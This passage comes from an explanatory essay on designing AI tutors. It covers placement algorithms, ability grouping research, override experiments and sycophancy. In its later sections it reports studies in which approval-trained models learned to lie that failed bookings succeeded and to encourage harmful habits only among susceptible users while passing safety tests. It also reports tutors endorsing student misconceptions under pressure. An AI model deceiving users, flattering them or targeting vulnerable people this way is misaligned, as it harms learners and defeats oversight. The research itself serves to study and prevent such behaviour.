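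Delay accounts for much of the early difference, because students can't complete college maths while they are still in the course before it. Among students the algorithm moved up in maths, the gap in completion was 20.8 points after one term, 10.2 after three and 7.6 after nine. Nearly two thirds of the original gap had closed by the ninth term, and a little more might have closed with more time.

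Much of the lasting harm came from students never reaching the college course. The moved-up group's counterparts had to take developmental maths first, and those who later enrolled in college maths completed it slightly more often than students who started there (74% against 69%). The developmental course may have taught them something, or the weaker students may have dropped out by then. A college that compared only the students who reached college maths would conclude that the developmental course had worked.

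Kopko and colleagues call the analysis of students on whom the systems disagreed exploratory, and they looked at many outcomes, which increases the risk of a false positive. They registered the trial (*Using Predictive Analytics to Track Students*) only in June 2021, after the placements had ended. These are reasons for caution about any single figure. But the groups depend only on information from before the random assignment, so the comparisons are still fair, and the differences in all four rows go in the same direction.

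*College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) combines the New York results with those of a similar trial in Wisconsin and Minnesota, covering 29,999 students in total. Students who skipped a developmental course because of the new system were again about 8 percentage points more likely to pass the college course, even if they had low high school grades. Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that letting more students into college courses mattered more than improving the predictions. However, only the New York colleges moved any students down into developmental courses, so all the evidence of harm comes from those colleges.

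Neither trial shows how students whom both systems placed low would do if they were placed higher. In New York, they made up nearly half of those who took the maths test, and none of them were randomly assigned to the college course. They may be the students who most need a slower start.

One easier problem from a tutor is also unlikely to harm a learner as much as a term in the wrong course. But the New York results are a serious warning about tutors that keep a learner on easier work for a whole term.

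### When a low forecast is meant to bring help

A forecast of failure can also prevent the failure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate so that they can help them. If the help works, the forecast turns out wrong.

Wisconsin ran such a system from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled each pupil's risk low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 pupils and found that the labels sorted them well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk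 group.

We can't tell from those figures what the labels did, so Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares pupils just above and just below a cut-off. For most pupils, the high-risk label began at a score of about 0.755. Pupils scoring 0.754 and 0.756 are practically alike, but only the first gets the label, so a jump in graduation at that point is probably the label's effect. The high-risk label seemed to raise the graduation rate by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. This is some evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect at the cut-off, but it doesn't establish that the label helped, and we can infer little from it about pupils with much lower scores.

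The scores greatly underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated around 80% of the time. This 45-point gap is much larger than any effect that Perdomo and colleagues found near the cut-off, so it was probably due to a badly calibrated model rather than to the warnings helping pupils. Whether a forecast comes true is therefore poor evidence of whether it helped or harmed the pupil.

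According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record the help that followed, which makes it hard to explain why the effect was so uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on grades or suspensions.

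A label can also do harm through the way people react to it. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former student, Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk. "You're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them," she said of the system. Her objection is a reason to test whether labels discourage students, though it can't show how often they do.

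Perdomo and colleagues argue that the main problem was a lack of help that reliably worked, which better forecasts would not have solved. They built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, not individual pupils. The 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk had a graduation rate of 68%, compared with 61% for the 11% ranked most at risk by a model that used all the data. Either model would have identified plenty of pupils who needed help. A tutor's builder can easily neglect the same problem by spending months on a better estimate of who will struggle and hardly any time checking whether the easier course works.

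### An override experiment for a tutor

In an override experiment, the tutor teaches some randomly chosen learners at a level other than the one the model recommends. The New York trial did this indirectly, by assigning students to systems that produced different placements. A builder can do it directly and more cheaply.

The experiment randomises learners whom the model would place at the easier level but whose estimates are close enough to the cut-off that teachers would accept either level. Half get the easier course, as recommended, and half get the standard one. Learners who would be taught the same way regardless add nothing to the comparison, as the maths averages in New York show. No one needs to be moved down, because the comparison already covers both levels. If the standard course is better, the builder can repeat the experiment with learners further below the cut-off, whom the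 New York trial couldn't test.

If a teacher sees the label or learners work together, one learner's placement may affect another's results, so the builder should randomise whole classes. To learn whether the label itself discourages learners, the builder would also have to vary what they are told separately from what they are taught, which takes four groups instead of two.

The difference in teaching should last as long as the placement normally would, such as a term. The tutor must not move students back to the recommended level after a few mistakes, or the two groups will end up with the same course. A test at the end of the term would partly measure material the easier group hadn't reached yet, so the builder should test again once that group has had time to catch up, perhaps a term later.

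Both groups should take the same test at the same time. It should cover both the easier and the standard material, with questthat neither group has practised, and the marker shouldn't know who was in which group. The tutor's own mastery estimate can't replace this test, because it is based on different problems for each group. Learners who quit or switch courses should still take the test, and their results should be counted with the group they were randomly assigned to. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake of counting only the students who reached college maths.

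A learner should be able to leave the experiment at any time, and a teacher should step in if the harder course is plainly too much for her. Before the experiment starts, the builder should also write down a rule for when to stop it for everyone. Checking the results five times and stopping the first time they pass the 5% level raises the risk of a false alarm to about 14%. A safer rule is to have someone outside the team check once, halfway through, and stop early only if the difference is very clear (p below 0.001).

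The number of learners depends mainly on how small an effect matters. Suppose that about half pass the test and the builder wants to detect a difference of 8 points, the size of the gain for students moved up in New York maths. With pass rates of 46% and 54%, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.46 \times 0.54 + 0.54 \times 0.46)}{0.08^2} \approx 610$$

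learners who take the final test, or about 1,220 in all. If a fifth of learners are likely to miss the test, the builder should start with about 760 in each group, though losses on that scale could also bias the result. Detecting 4 points would take four times as many. Randomising classes of 25 could more than triple the number, to about 2,070 per group, if a tenth of the variation in results lies between classes.

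Few schools have that many learners near one cut-off. Comparing test scores instead of pass rates reduces the number needed, because a pass rate doesn't distinguish narrow failures from bad ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 8 percentage points near a 50% pass rate corresponds to about 0.2 standard deviations, which takes roughly 390 learners per group to detect. Adjusting for earlier results reduces the number further. A vendor can also pool learners from many schools, as long as it randomises within each school.

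If the group in the easier course does worse, the placement is holding these learners back on average, and the label is self-fulfilling to that extent. If it does better, the easier course is justified for learners like them. A difference near zero is harder to interpret. With 610 learners in each group, the margin of error is about 5.6 points either way, so the easier course could still be causing harm as large as the 5-point loss in New York maths. It could also be hurting learners like Ana and helping others like Chloe, which the average would not show. A builder who suspects this should choose the subgroups in advance and recruit enough learners for each.

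For a choice that lasts only minutes, the builder can run a much smaller experiment. When the tutor would set an easier problem, it sets a standard one instead at random, say one time in ten. This quickly shows whether the tutor is underestimating learners who could already do the harder work. It can't show how much a term of easier work holds them back, so the longer experiment is still needed.

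Overriding a few percent of the placements near the cut-off is still worthwhile after the experiment, because it shows how learners whom the model would have placed low do at the standard level. Ordinary records lack this information. The builder can use these results to retrain the model and to notice if a change to either course means the experiment's finding no longer holds.

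## Deciding how far a placement restricts a learner and when it expires

An override experiment takes at least a term, and the tutor has to place learners in the meantime. Four of the builder's choices largely determine how much a wrong placement harms them.

If an AI tutor estimates that Ana is probably not ready for equations with fractions, it can lower the level by giving her a course without fractions, or add support by keeping the fractions and reteaching what she is missing just before she needs it. It can cap the difficulty of her problems or leave it open. It can retest her every few weeks, once a term or never. It can keep counting her mistakes from September in full or give them less weight over time. If it lowers the level, caps the difficulty, never retests her and never reduces the weight of old mistakes, one careless week can determine what she learns all year.

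Most of the evidence on these choices comes from schools, which have sorted pupils by attainment for about a century.

### How low groups can lose out

Tracking means teaching pupils in separate classes, courses or schools according to their attainment. English schools often use a milder form called setting, which sorts pupils separately for each subject. The usual argument for both is that teachers can pitch a lesson better when pupils are at a similar level.

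Terrin and Triventi (2022), in *The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality*, describe several ways tracking can still hurt pupils in the bottom groups. These pupils no longer learn alongside stronger classmates, and the best teachers may prefer to teach the top groups. Standards and expectations are often lower, and schools may spend less on low groups. Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The Student Grouping Study*, add that low sets tend to get a narrower curriculum and less qualified teachers.

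Of the ways a low school track restricts pupils, an AI tutor can most easily reproduce the narrower curriculum, since leaving out fractions may take a single rule. It can also slow the pace, for instance by requiring five right answers in a row at every easy step. A vendor could reproduce weaker teaching by running the easier course on a cheaper language model or spending less on checking its lessons. A low estimate of a pupil's ability can have much the same effect as a teacher's low expectations if it makes the tutor give hints sooner or accept thinner explanations. Only the loss of classmates doesn't carry over, unless a school seats pupils by the tutor's levels.

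The curriculum probably deserves the most attention. In an older review, Loveless found that separate classes had no appreciable effect on achievement when the curriculum was identical, but that adjusting the curriculum to students' ability seemed to raise achievement, especially among high-ability students.

### The Student Grouping Study

Hodgen and colleagues compared English secondary schools that taught maths in sets with schools that taught it in mixed classes. They followed pupils through Years 7 and 8, from age 11 to 13, between September 2022 and July 2024. Schools won't readily change how they group pupils for the sake of an experiment, so the researchers didn't randomise. They recruited 28 mixed schools and matched them with 69 similar schools that used sets. The main analysis covers 14,877 pupils in 89 of the 97 schools, and a negative figure means that pupils did worse in the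 mixed schools:

| Pupils | Number | Effect of mixed classes on maths (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14,877 | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.03 |
| Low attainers on entry | 4,378 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| High attainers on entry | 5,139 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Eligible for free school meals | 2,883 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

Only the effect on high attainers is statistically significant. A drop of 0.14 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. For low attainers, the results are consistent with sets helping slightly or doing modest harm.

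Low attainers were less confident in mixed classes, by 0.13 standard deviations in general and 0.19 in maths, though the researchers had expected them to be more confident. The maths figure covers only 2,300 low attainers, about half of those in the main analysis. A head of maths at a mixed school told the researchers that weaker pupils' confidence is "shattered as they witness others repeatedly having more success", which may explain the difference.

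The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods in English schools, funded the study and gives its main result a low-to-moderate security rating. Nearly 30% of pupils dropped out of the analysis (31.7% in the setting schools and 25.0% in the mixed ones). Inspectors had rated 15% of the mixed schools as requiring improvement, compared with 3% of the setting schools. That difference alone could easily produce a gap of 0.05. Few English schools teach maths in mixed classes for both years, so those that do may also be unusual in ways nobody measured.

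One of the study's checks fits its main results poorly, although Hodgen and colleagues call the pattern similar. In that check, the estimated effect was almost the same near the bottom of the range of final scores (−0.051 at the 10th percentile) as near the top (−0.049 at the 90th). The two analyses needn't agree, because the check sorts pupils by how they finished and the main analysis by how they started.

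Marks (2026), in *Does the Student Grouping Study really support a call to back setting?*, argues that it doesn't. Twelve of the 30 heads of maths surveyed at mixed-attainment schools reported a separate "nurture group" for pupils who weren't ready for the main classes. Marks compares this to a medical trial in which 40% of the hospitals offering one treatment switch their sickest patients to the other. The comparison between setting and mixed teaching is therefore least clear for the lowest attainers, who were the study's main focus. Marks also objects that mixed-attainment schools work within a system built around sets, so the study can't show what mixed teaching might achieve under better conditions. Lawrence Wishart's *Rendered invisible* argues that even a proven gain for top sets wouldn't settle whether schools should use sets, because schools first have to decide what education is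 for.

The researchers are cautious too. Hodgen told the teachers' magazine Tes, in *Why mixed-ability teaching is down, but not out* (2026), that he hoped schools wouldn't "change things overnight".

Someone building an AI tutor can learn more from what happened in the lessons than from the averages. Mixed classes moved at about the pace of bottom sets. Their teachers gave high attainers harder problems but hardly any teaching on them. The problems often had little to do with the lesson, and the class rarely discussed them.

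The low sets seem to have avoided some of the usual disadvantages. Among 68 heads of maths at schools that used sets, 13 said that subject experts tended to teach the lower sets and six said the higher ones. All pupils in England are also entitled to the whole maths curriculum. The finding that sets did low attainers little harm therefore shouldn't reassure a builder whose easier course leaves out half the algebra. The study also compares whole schools, so it doesn't show how a pupil in the bottom set would have done one set higher.

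### Why some low groups gain

Earlier reviews disagree about how ability grouping affects low attainers. *What One Hundred Years of Research Says About the Effects of Ability* (Steenbergen-Hu, Makel and Olszewski-Kubilius, 2016) combined 13 earlier meta-analyses and found almost no benefit from sorting a year group into separate classes by ability (effect sizes of 0.04 to 0.06). Hodgen and colleagues cite this review as evidence that setting slightly harms low attainers and slightly helps high attainers, but the review found that the effects did not vary with ability.

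Terrin and Triventi pooled research on secondary schools from 2000 to 2021 and found no significant effect on average achievement (−0.063) but an increase in inequality (0.117). Their review includes countries that send pupils to different kinds of school, which separates them much more than setting does. Inequality can also rise because high achievers gain, even if low achievers lose nothing. *Four decades of research on the effects of detracking reform* gives more direct evidence of harm. It found that low achievers gained when schools abolished tracks, while average and high achievers were unaffected. Its estimate for low achievers is 0.113 or 0.283, depending on the statistical model, and comes from only six studies.

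Two more flexible kinds of grouping did better in Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues' review. Small groups within a class had effects of 0.19 to 0.30, and grouping pupils of different ages by their level in one subject had an effect of 0.26. A tutor does something similar to the second when it teaches a learner at her current level regardless of her age.

The strongest case for separate teaching comes from Kenya. In *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2010) studied 121 primary schools that had just received money to split their only first-grade class in two. In 60 randomly chosen schools, the top half of pupils by exam score went into one class and the bottom half into the other. The other 61 schools assigned pupils to the two classes at random. After 18 months, pupils in the tracked schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than those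 in the untracked schools. After adjusting for pupils' earlier results, the researchers found gains of 0.19 for the top half and 0.16 for the bottom half. A year after the programme ended, pupils in the tracked schools were still 0.16 ahead.

Duflo and colleagues think the gain came from teaching closer to pupils' level. Kenyan teachers have good reason to aim lessons at their best pupils, because the system judges teachers by an exam that many of the others drop out before taking. In a mixed class, much of the lesson can be too hard for the weakest pupils. In a class of lower-scoring pupils, the teacher could start with what they needed, and the bottom half did gain comparatively more in the most basic skills. The researchers couldn't observe the level of the lessons directly, but their explanation also fits the finding that pupils just above and just below the cut-off finished with no detectable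 difference, although those just above had much stronger classmates.

These low classes differed from the ones that worry critics of tracking. A lottery assigned teachers to classes, so the weaker pupils weren't systematically given the weaker teachers. The pupils were also learning letters and counting, which every pupil needs. In the New York colleges, by contrast, students with a low placement had to take another course before the one they needed, and many never reached it.

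The Kenyan classes did better than lessons aimed at other students. A tutor that teaches one learner at a time already avoids that mismatch, and it can help Ana with fractions without removing them from her lessons. Lowering her level is therefore likely to help less than it did in Kenya.

### When a teacher believes the label

A placement can also affect learners through the people who see it. The classic experiment is Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), at a primary school in California. They gave the pupils an IQ test and told teachers that it could predict who was about to make rapid progress. They then picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told teachers that the test had identified them. A year later, these pupils had gained about four more IQ points than their classmates. The effect came almost entirely from the first two grades, and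 in first grade it was about 15 points. Critics replied that the test was unreliable for children so young.

In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments of this kind. The average effect on IQ was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it was close to zero when teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before hearing the prediction. In a 1985 reanalysis, he and Anthony Bryk estimated the effect at about 0.41 standard deviations when teachers had not met the pupils, falling by about 0.16 for each week they had known them. Teachers apparently trusted what they had seen of a child's work more than a researcher's forecast.

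In a 2005 review of 35 years of research, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies in classrooms are real but typically small, and are more likely to fade than to build up over the years. Teachers' expectations predict results mainly because they are accurate. But Jussim and Harber thought the effects might be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups. Michela Carlana's 2019 study in Italy is consistent with this. Girls fell further behind boys in maths when their maths teacher held stronger gender stereotypes, and they went on to choose less demanding high schools.

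Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyungmin Kang (2020) looked for longer-term effects in American data in which two teachers each predicted how far the same tenth-grade student would go in education. Where the teachers disagreed, students of the more optimistic ones were more likely to finish college. The researchers estimate that raising a teacher's expectation by 10% raises the chance of finishing by about 1.2%. The estimate assumes that the optimistic teacher hadn't noticed something real that the other had missed, which is hard to rule out.

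The classroom experiments mostly raised expectations, since few researchers would tell a teacher to expect little of a child. The effect of a low label is therefore less certain than that of a high one. Still, Raudenbush's result suggests that a tutor's label would do most damage early in the term, when teachers have the least evidence of their own. Many schools will want a dashboard of levels in the first week. A vendor could hold back overall levels for the first three weeks and show teachers only specific things to work on, such as "has not yet added fractions with different denominators".

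### Teaching below grade level or supporting grade-level work

Research on software offers some support for both approaches. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian (2019) tested Mindspark, a program that sets work at each pupil's current level, with 619 pupils in Delhi. The average sixth-grader was about two and a half grades behind in maths, and the average ninth-grader about four and a half. A lottery gave half the pupils free places at after-school centres. After four and a half months, the winners were ahead of the other pupils by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. Weaker pupils made the largest gains relative to similar pupils who had lost the lottery. J-PAL, a research network based at MIT, funded the trial.

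But the researchers found no significant gain in maths in the schools' own exams, which covered grade-level material. Pupils who are four grades behind can learn a lot and still be unable to do their class's work. The centres also provided extra hours and small-group teaching, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from setting the right level.

ASSISTments takes the opposite approach. Teachers set their ordinary homework, and the platform immediately shows pupils whether each answer is right and gives teachers a report. Jeremy Roschelle, Mingyu Feng and colleagues (2016) tested it with 2,850 seventh-graders in 43 Maine schools, in a study funded by the US Department of Education. Pupils in the schools that got the platform scored 0.18 standard deviations higher at the end of the year, and those who had started out weak gained more. Support with grade-level work can therefore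 help weak pupils, at least when they are not years behind.

Neither trial compared the two approaches with each other. *Accelerate, Don't Remediate* (2021) does, but its publishers are TNTP, an education consultancy, and Zearn, a non-profit that makes a maths platform built around grade-level lessons. The report uses Zearn's records to compare classes that began the year with material from earlier grades with classes that began with grade-level work and went back only when pupils needed it. The classes that began with grade-level work completed 27% more grade-level lessons and struggled less.

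This evidence is weaker than it sounds, even apart from Zearn's interest in the result. Teachers chose the approach themselves, and may have gone back to last year's lessons because their pupils were having more trouble. A class that spends the autumn on those lessons also has less time for this year's, so it will complete fewer of this year's lessons however much it learns. A convincing study would assign the approach at random and give everyone the same independent test.

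### Choosing the settings

For a learner near the cut-off, adding support is a better default than lowering the level. She keeps working on the material she will need later, and the results from New York and Maine both favour this approach. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Within class attainment grouping setting and streaming* estimates that grouping within a class adds three months' progress on average, while setting or streaming loses one month. One possible reason it suggests is that groups within a class are more likely to follow the same curriculum. But reteaching a missing skill in the middle of a harder lesson makes the lesson longer. For a learner several years behind, like those in Delhi, reteaching would leave little time for the lesson itself. Lowering the level makes sense for her if the tutor teaches the skills she needs to rejoin the course and tracks how far she still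 has to go.

Capping the difficulty spares a learner some failure, and the confidence results from the mixed schools suggest this matters. But if low attainers lost confidence because they watched classmates succeed, a tutor can avoid the problem by not showing them other people's progress. A cap also hides evidence that a placement is wrong. Leaving difficulty open avoids this, but the results for high attainers in mixed classes show that making harder problems available isn't enough. The tutor also has to connect those problems to the current topic, teach the method and respond to the learner's attempt.

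Frequent retesting matters because first placements are often wrong. Tes' *Setting is a risky game* reports that researchers found almost a third of pupils in English schools were in the wrong maths set, and that girls were more likely than boys to be placed too low. Schools find these mistakes hard to correct. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Setting pupils by attainment unlikely to boost attainment* describes a trial that gave 127 schools chances to reassign pupils during the year, but teachers struggled with the approach, and Hodgen and colleagues report that timetables got in the way. An AI tutor can move a learner overnight because it has no timetable to work around.

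The pass rates for the four-question check from the accuracy audit can help decide how often to test. Learners pass it 82% of the time if they have the skill and 3% of the time if they lack it. If the tutor gives a new version every four weeks over a 12-week term, a learner who has the skill has less than a 1% chance of failing all three, while one who still lacks it has about an 8% chance of passing at least once. Weekly tests would raise the chance of a learner without the skill passing at least once to 28%. Since an unready learner can get extra support in the standard course, testing every four weeks is a reasonable start.

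The questions should cover the skills that the standard course builds on. If they cover fractions, which the easier course never taught, Ana will fail for lack of teaching, which is also why her label came true. Moving up isn't enough on its own, so a tutor that moves Ana up should first teach her what the standard class has already covered. Research by England's National Institute of Teaching, reported in Tes's *Moving sets during school year 'rarely' leads to better attainment* (2026), found no link between changing sets mid-year and better results. That is only a correlation, but a pupil who changes course in February has missed what the new class did in the autumn.

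Old evidence should count for less over time, because learners improve and forget. Standard BKT ignores the time between answers, so an estimate stays the same after six months without new ones. Giving old answers less weight doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose Ana got three out of ten fraction questions right in September and has seen none since. If an answer loses half its weight every four weeks, each one counts for an eighth after 12 weeks. But her weighted score is still 30%, because the right and wrong answers have lost weight equally.

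The estimate has to fade towards something, and the obvious candidate is what the tutor would assume about a new learner. Say that new learners get 60% of these questions right, and that this assumption carries the weight of four answers. Ana's estimate in September and 12 weeks later is then

$$\frac{3 + 2.4}{10 + 4} \approx 39\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.375 + 2.4}{1.25 + 4} \approx 53\%$$

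If the cut-off for the standard course is 50%, her placement expires automatically. For a learner who got nine out of ten, the same formula lowers the estimate from 81% to 67%, which is a good reason to check whether she still remembers the material. A builder can choose how quickly old answers lose weight by testing how well answers of different ages predict new ones.

Even with fading, a learner who starts very poorly can stay below the cut-off for a long time, so it is safer to give every low placement an expiry date as well, such as the end of the term. On that date, the learner returns to the standard course with support unless a fresh test gives a reason to keep her where she is.

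## Checking what the tutor is rewarded for

An expiry date limits how long a wrong estimate can hold Ana back. It wouldn't help the boy in the earlier example whose tutor made him feel guilty about logging off, because the tutor's estimate of him was right. If a builder rewards a tutor for keeping learners in the app, the tutor can learn through training which messages work on which learners, including ones that make them feel guilty, without a programmer writing a rule for it.

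Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to give the kind of reply that scores highly. Product testing can have a similar effect without training. If a company tests two sets of instructions for its tutor every week and keeps whichever gets more thumbs-up from users, the tutor will drift towards whatever people like in the moment.

A learner model makes this worse, for a reason that simple arithmetic brings out. Suppose that praising wrong answers raises approval by 50 percentage points among the 2% of learners who badly want reassurance, and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. If the tutor treats all learners alike, overall approval changes by 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 10 = −8.8 points, so training discourages the praise. If the tutor can tell the learners apart, it can praise wrong answers only to the 2%, and approval rises by one point. In general, when a share *p* of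 learners is susceptible, a tactic that gains *g* among them and loses *l* among the rest pays off for an undiscriminating tutor only if

$$pg > (1-p)l$$

For a tutor that can pick out the susceptible learners, it pays off whenever *g* is above zero, however few they are.

### Models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would lead a model to use such tactics. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

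In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

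The researchers then changed the second setting so that only some users rewarded encouragement. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held with cues that didn't describe anyone as gullible. A tutor's records of how a learner has reacted to praise could presumably serve as such a cue.

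The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, often showed no change after training. For example, when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched the original's.

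This is early evidence. All the users were simulated, none of the conversations was a lesson, and a short description made the susceptible users easier to identify than real ones might be. Training on approval also made Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters more harmful, so the problem isn't limited to Llama. But all of these are small models from 2024.

### What later work confirmed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Routine evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released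 it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

This supports Williams and colleagues' finding that approval can reward bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but it doesn't confirm that a model trained on real users' ratings singles out susceptible users. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

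Companies have an obvious motive to keep using approval as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the "Love" reactions users gave its replies. These reactions correlated with users staying long term, but the paper warns that rewarding them alone would put too much weight on a positive tone. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) classify steering people towards prolonged or repeated use as a separate category of manipulation.

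One partial remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators judged an AI consultant's advice after seeing its simulated consequences. Models trained on these ratings gave significantly more useful advice than models trained on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. A tutor could likewise wait until learners have tried a similar problem alone before asking whether an explanation helped. RLHS didn't test teaching, so a builder would have to check that this works. After its failed update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement for a tutor, but a learner can be satisfied for months without learning much.

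### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Sycophancy is a particular problem in tutors, because learners often have wrong ideas and can't easily tell when the tutor should have corrected them. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) asked five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's guess, such as "Is it C?" For the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, a wrong guess lowered accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by almost as much. The gap between the best and worst cases was about 30 points for this model and 8 for GPT-4o. Students' guesses swayed GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4.1 was newer and generally more capable.

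The models had to answer with a single letter, with no room to work through the problem, and they weren't told to act as tutors. Some of their shift toward the student's guess may even be reasonable, since the guess is weak evidence about the answer. But an answer that shifts this way is useless for checking the guess. Arvin worries that such models would help strong students, who tend to suggest right answers, and reinforce the mistakes of weaker ones.

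Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested newer models in short conversations. A simulated student stated a common misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pressed it to agree. The test covered 252 misconceptions in six subjects, each with three kinds of pressure and three levels of confidence. The table gives the share of replies that endorsed or blurred the misconception after the pressure:

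| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Using advanced ideas that don't apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appealing to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asking the tutor not to say the answer is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The overall rates are nearly identical, but the two models have different weaknesses. A school whose pupils are anxious about being wrong would have more reason to worry about GPT-5.2. Among students who used advanced ideas, Claude also gave in more often to those who sounded hesitant (27%) than to those who sounded most confident (14%). The misconceptions were the same, so this is close to the comparison an auditor needs, though a hesitant student isn't necessarily susceptible.

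The 14% could be too high or too low. The researchers scored only the reply that followed the pressure, so some failures may be mistakes the models would have made without it. The researchers also made the final call when the two language-model judges disagreed, and they called 520 of the 530 disputed replies sycophantic. But when they checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, they found 10 that should have failed. If that rate holds for all the replies that both judges passed, the true figure is about 23%.

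An automated check can miss sycophantic replies. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, flagged none of its own replies, although the final labels counted 322 of them as sycophantic. It also missed most of Claude's failures, so the main problem seems to have been a lenient standard rather than favouritism. A polite correction can look much like politely giving in, so a person should read at least a sample of the replies.

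A sycophantic tutor can also mislead without endorsing an obvious mistake. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes students who defer to an AI's feedback as a second opinion, without realising that it depends on their earlier answers and that much of it restates what they already thought.

### Dependence and agency

A learner may also come to rely on a tutor even if it never says anything false. SafeTutors, the benchmark by Hazra and colleagues, sorts tutoring harms into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks. The rise in harm from 17.7% to 77.8% described earlier concerns the category for a learner's relationship with the tutor. That category covers too much trust in the AI's authority, dependence and loss of agency, and emotional attachment.

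The benchmark has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, in maths, physics and chemistry. Three language models vote on whether a tutor's response shows the harm in question. GPT-5-mini's harm rate in this category was 14% when a maths student wrote only once, but 88% in longer conversations.

These rates don't estimate how often ordinary lessons go wrong, because the conversations are designed to escalate towards a chosen harm. The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to check that the conversations were unsafe enough to include. The longer conversations contain different questions from the single-turn test, so length may not explain the whole increase. The benchmark scores what the tutor writes, so it can't show that any student became dependent.

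It does show how easily the wrong measure could reassure a buyer. Averaged over the three subjects, the rate of informational harm, such as made-up facts and misleading explanations, fell from about 61% in single replies to 12% in conversations. A buyer who checked only the accuracy of the longer conversations would conclude that the tutors had become much safer.

### Rewarding the right answer

Since approval is such a poor guide, a builder might reward the tutor for getting students to solve problems. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, found out what happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as a maths tutor, with Llama-3.1-8B as the student. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and language-model judges decided whether the tutor had been helpful and had kept the solution to itself. The reward was

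$$r = s - \lambda v$$

Here *s* is the share of the student's attempts that were right, *v* is 1 if any judge rejected the conversation and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for a rejection. The researchers then tested the tutors on 500 new problems:

| Reward in training | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations giving the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
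| Solving only (λ = 0) | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Judges' verdicts only | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

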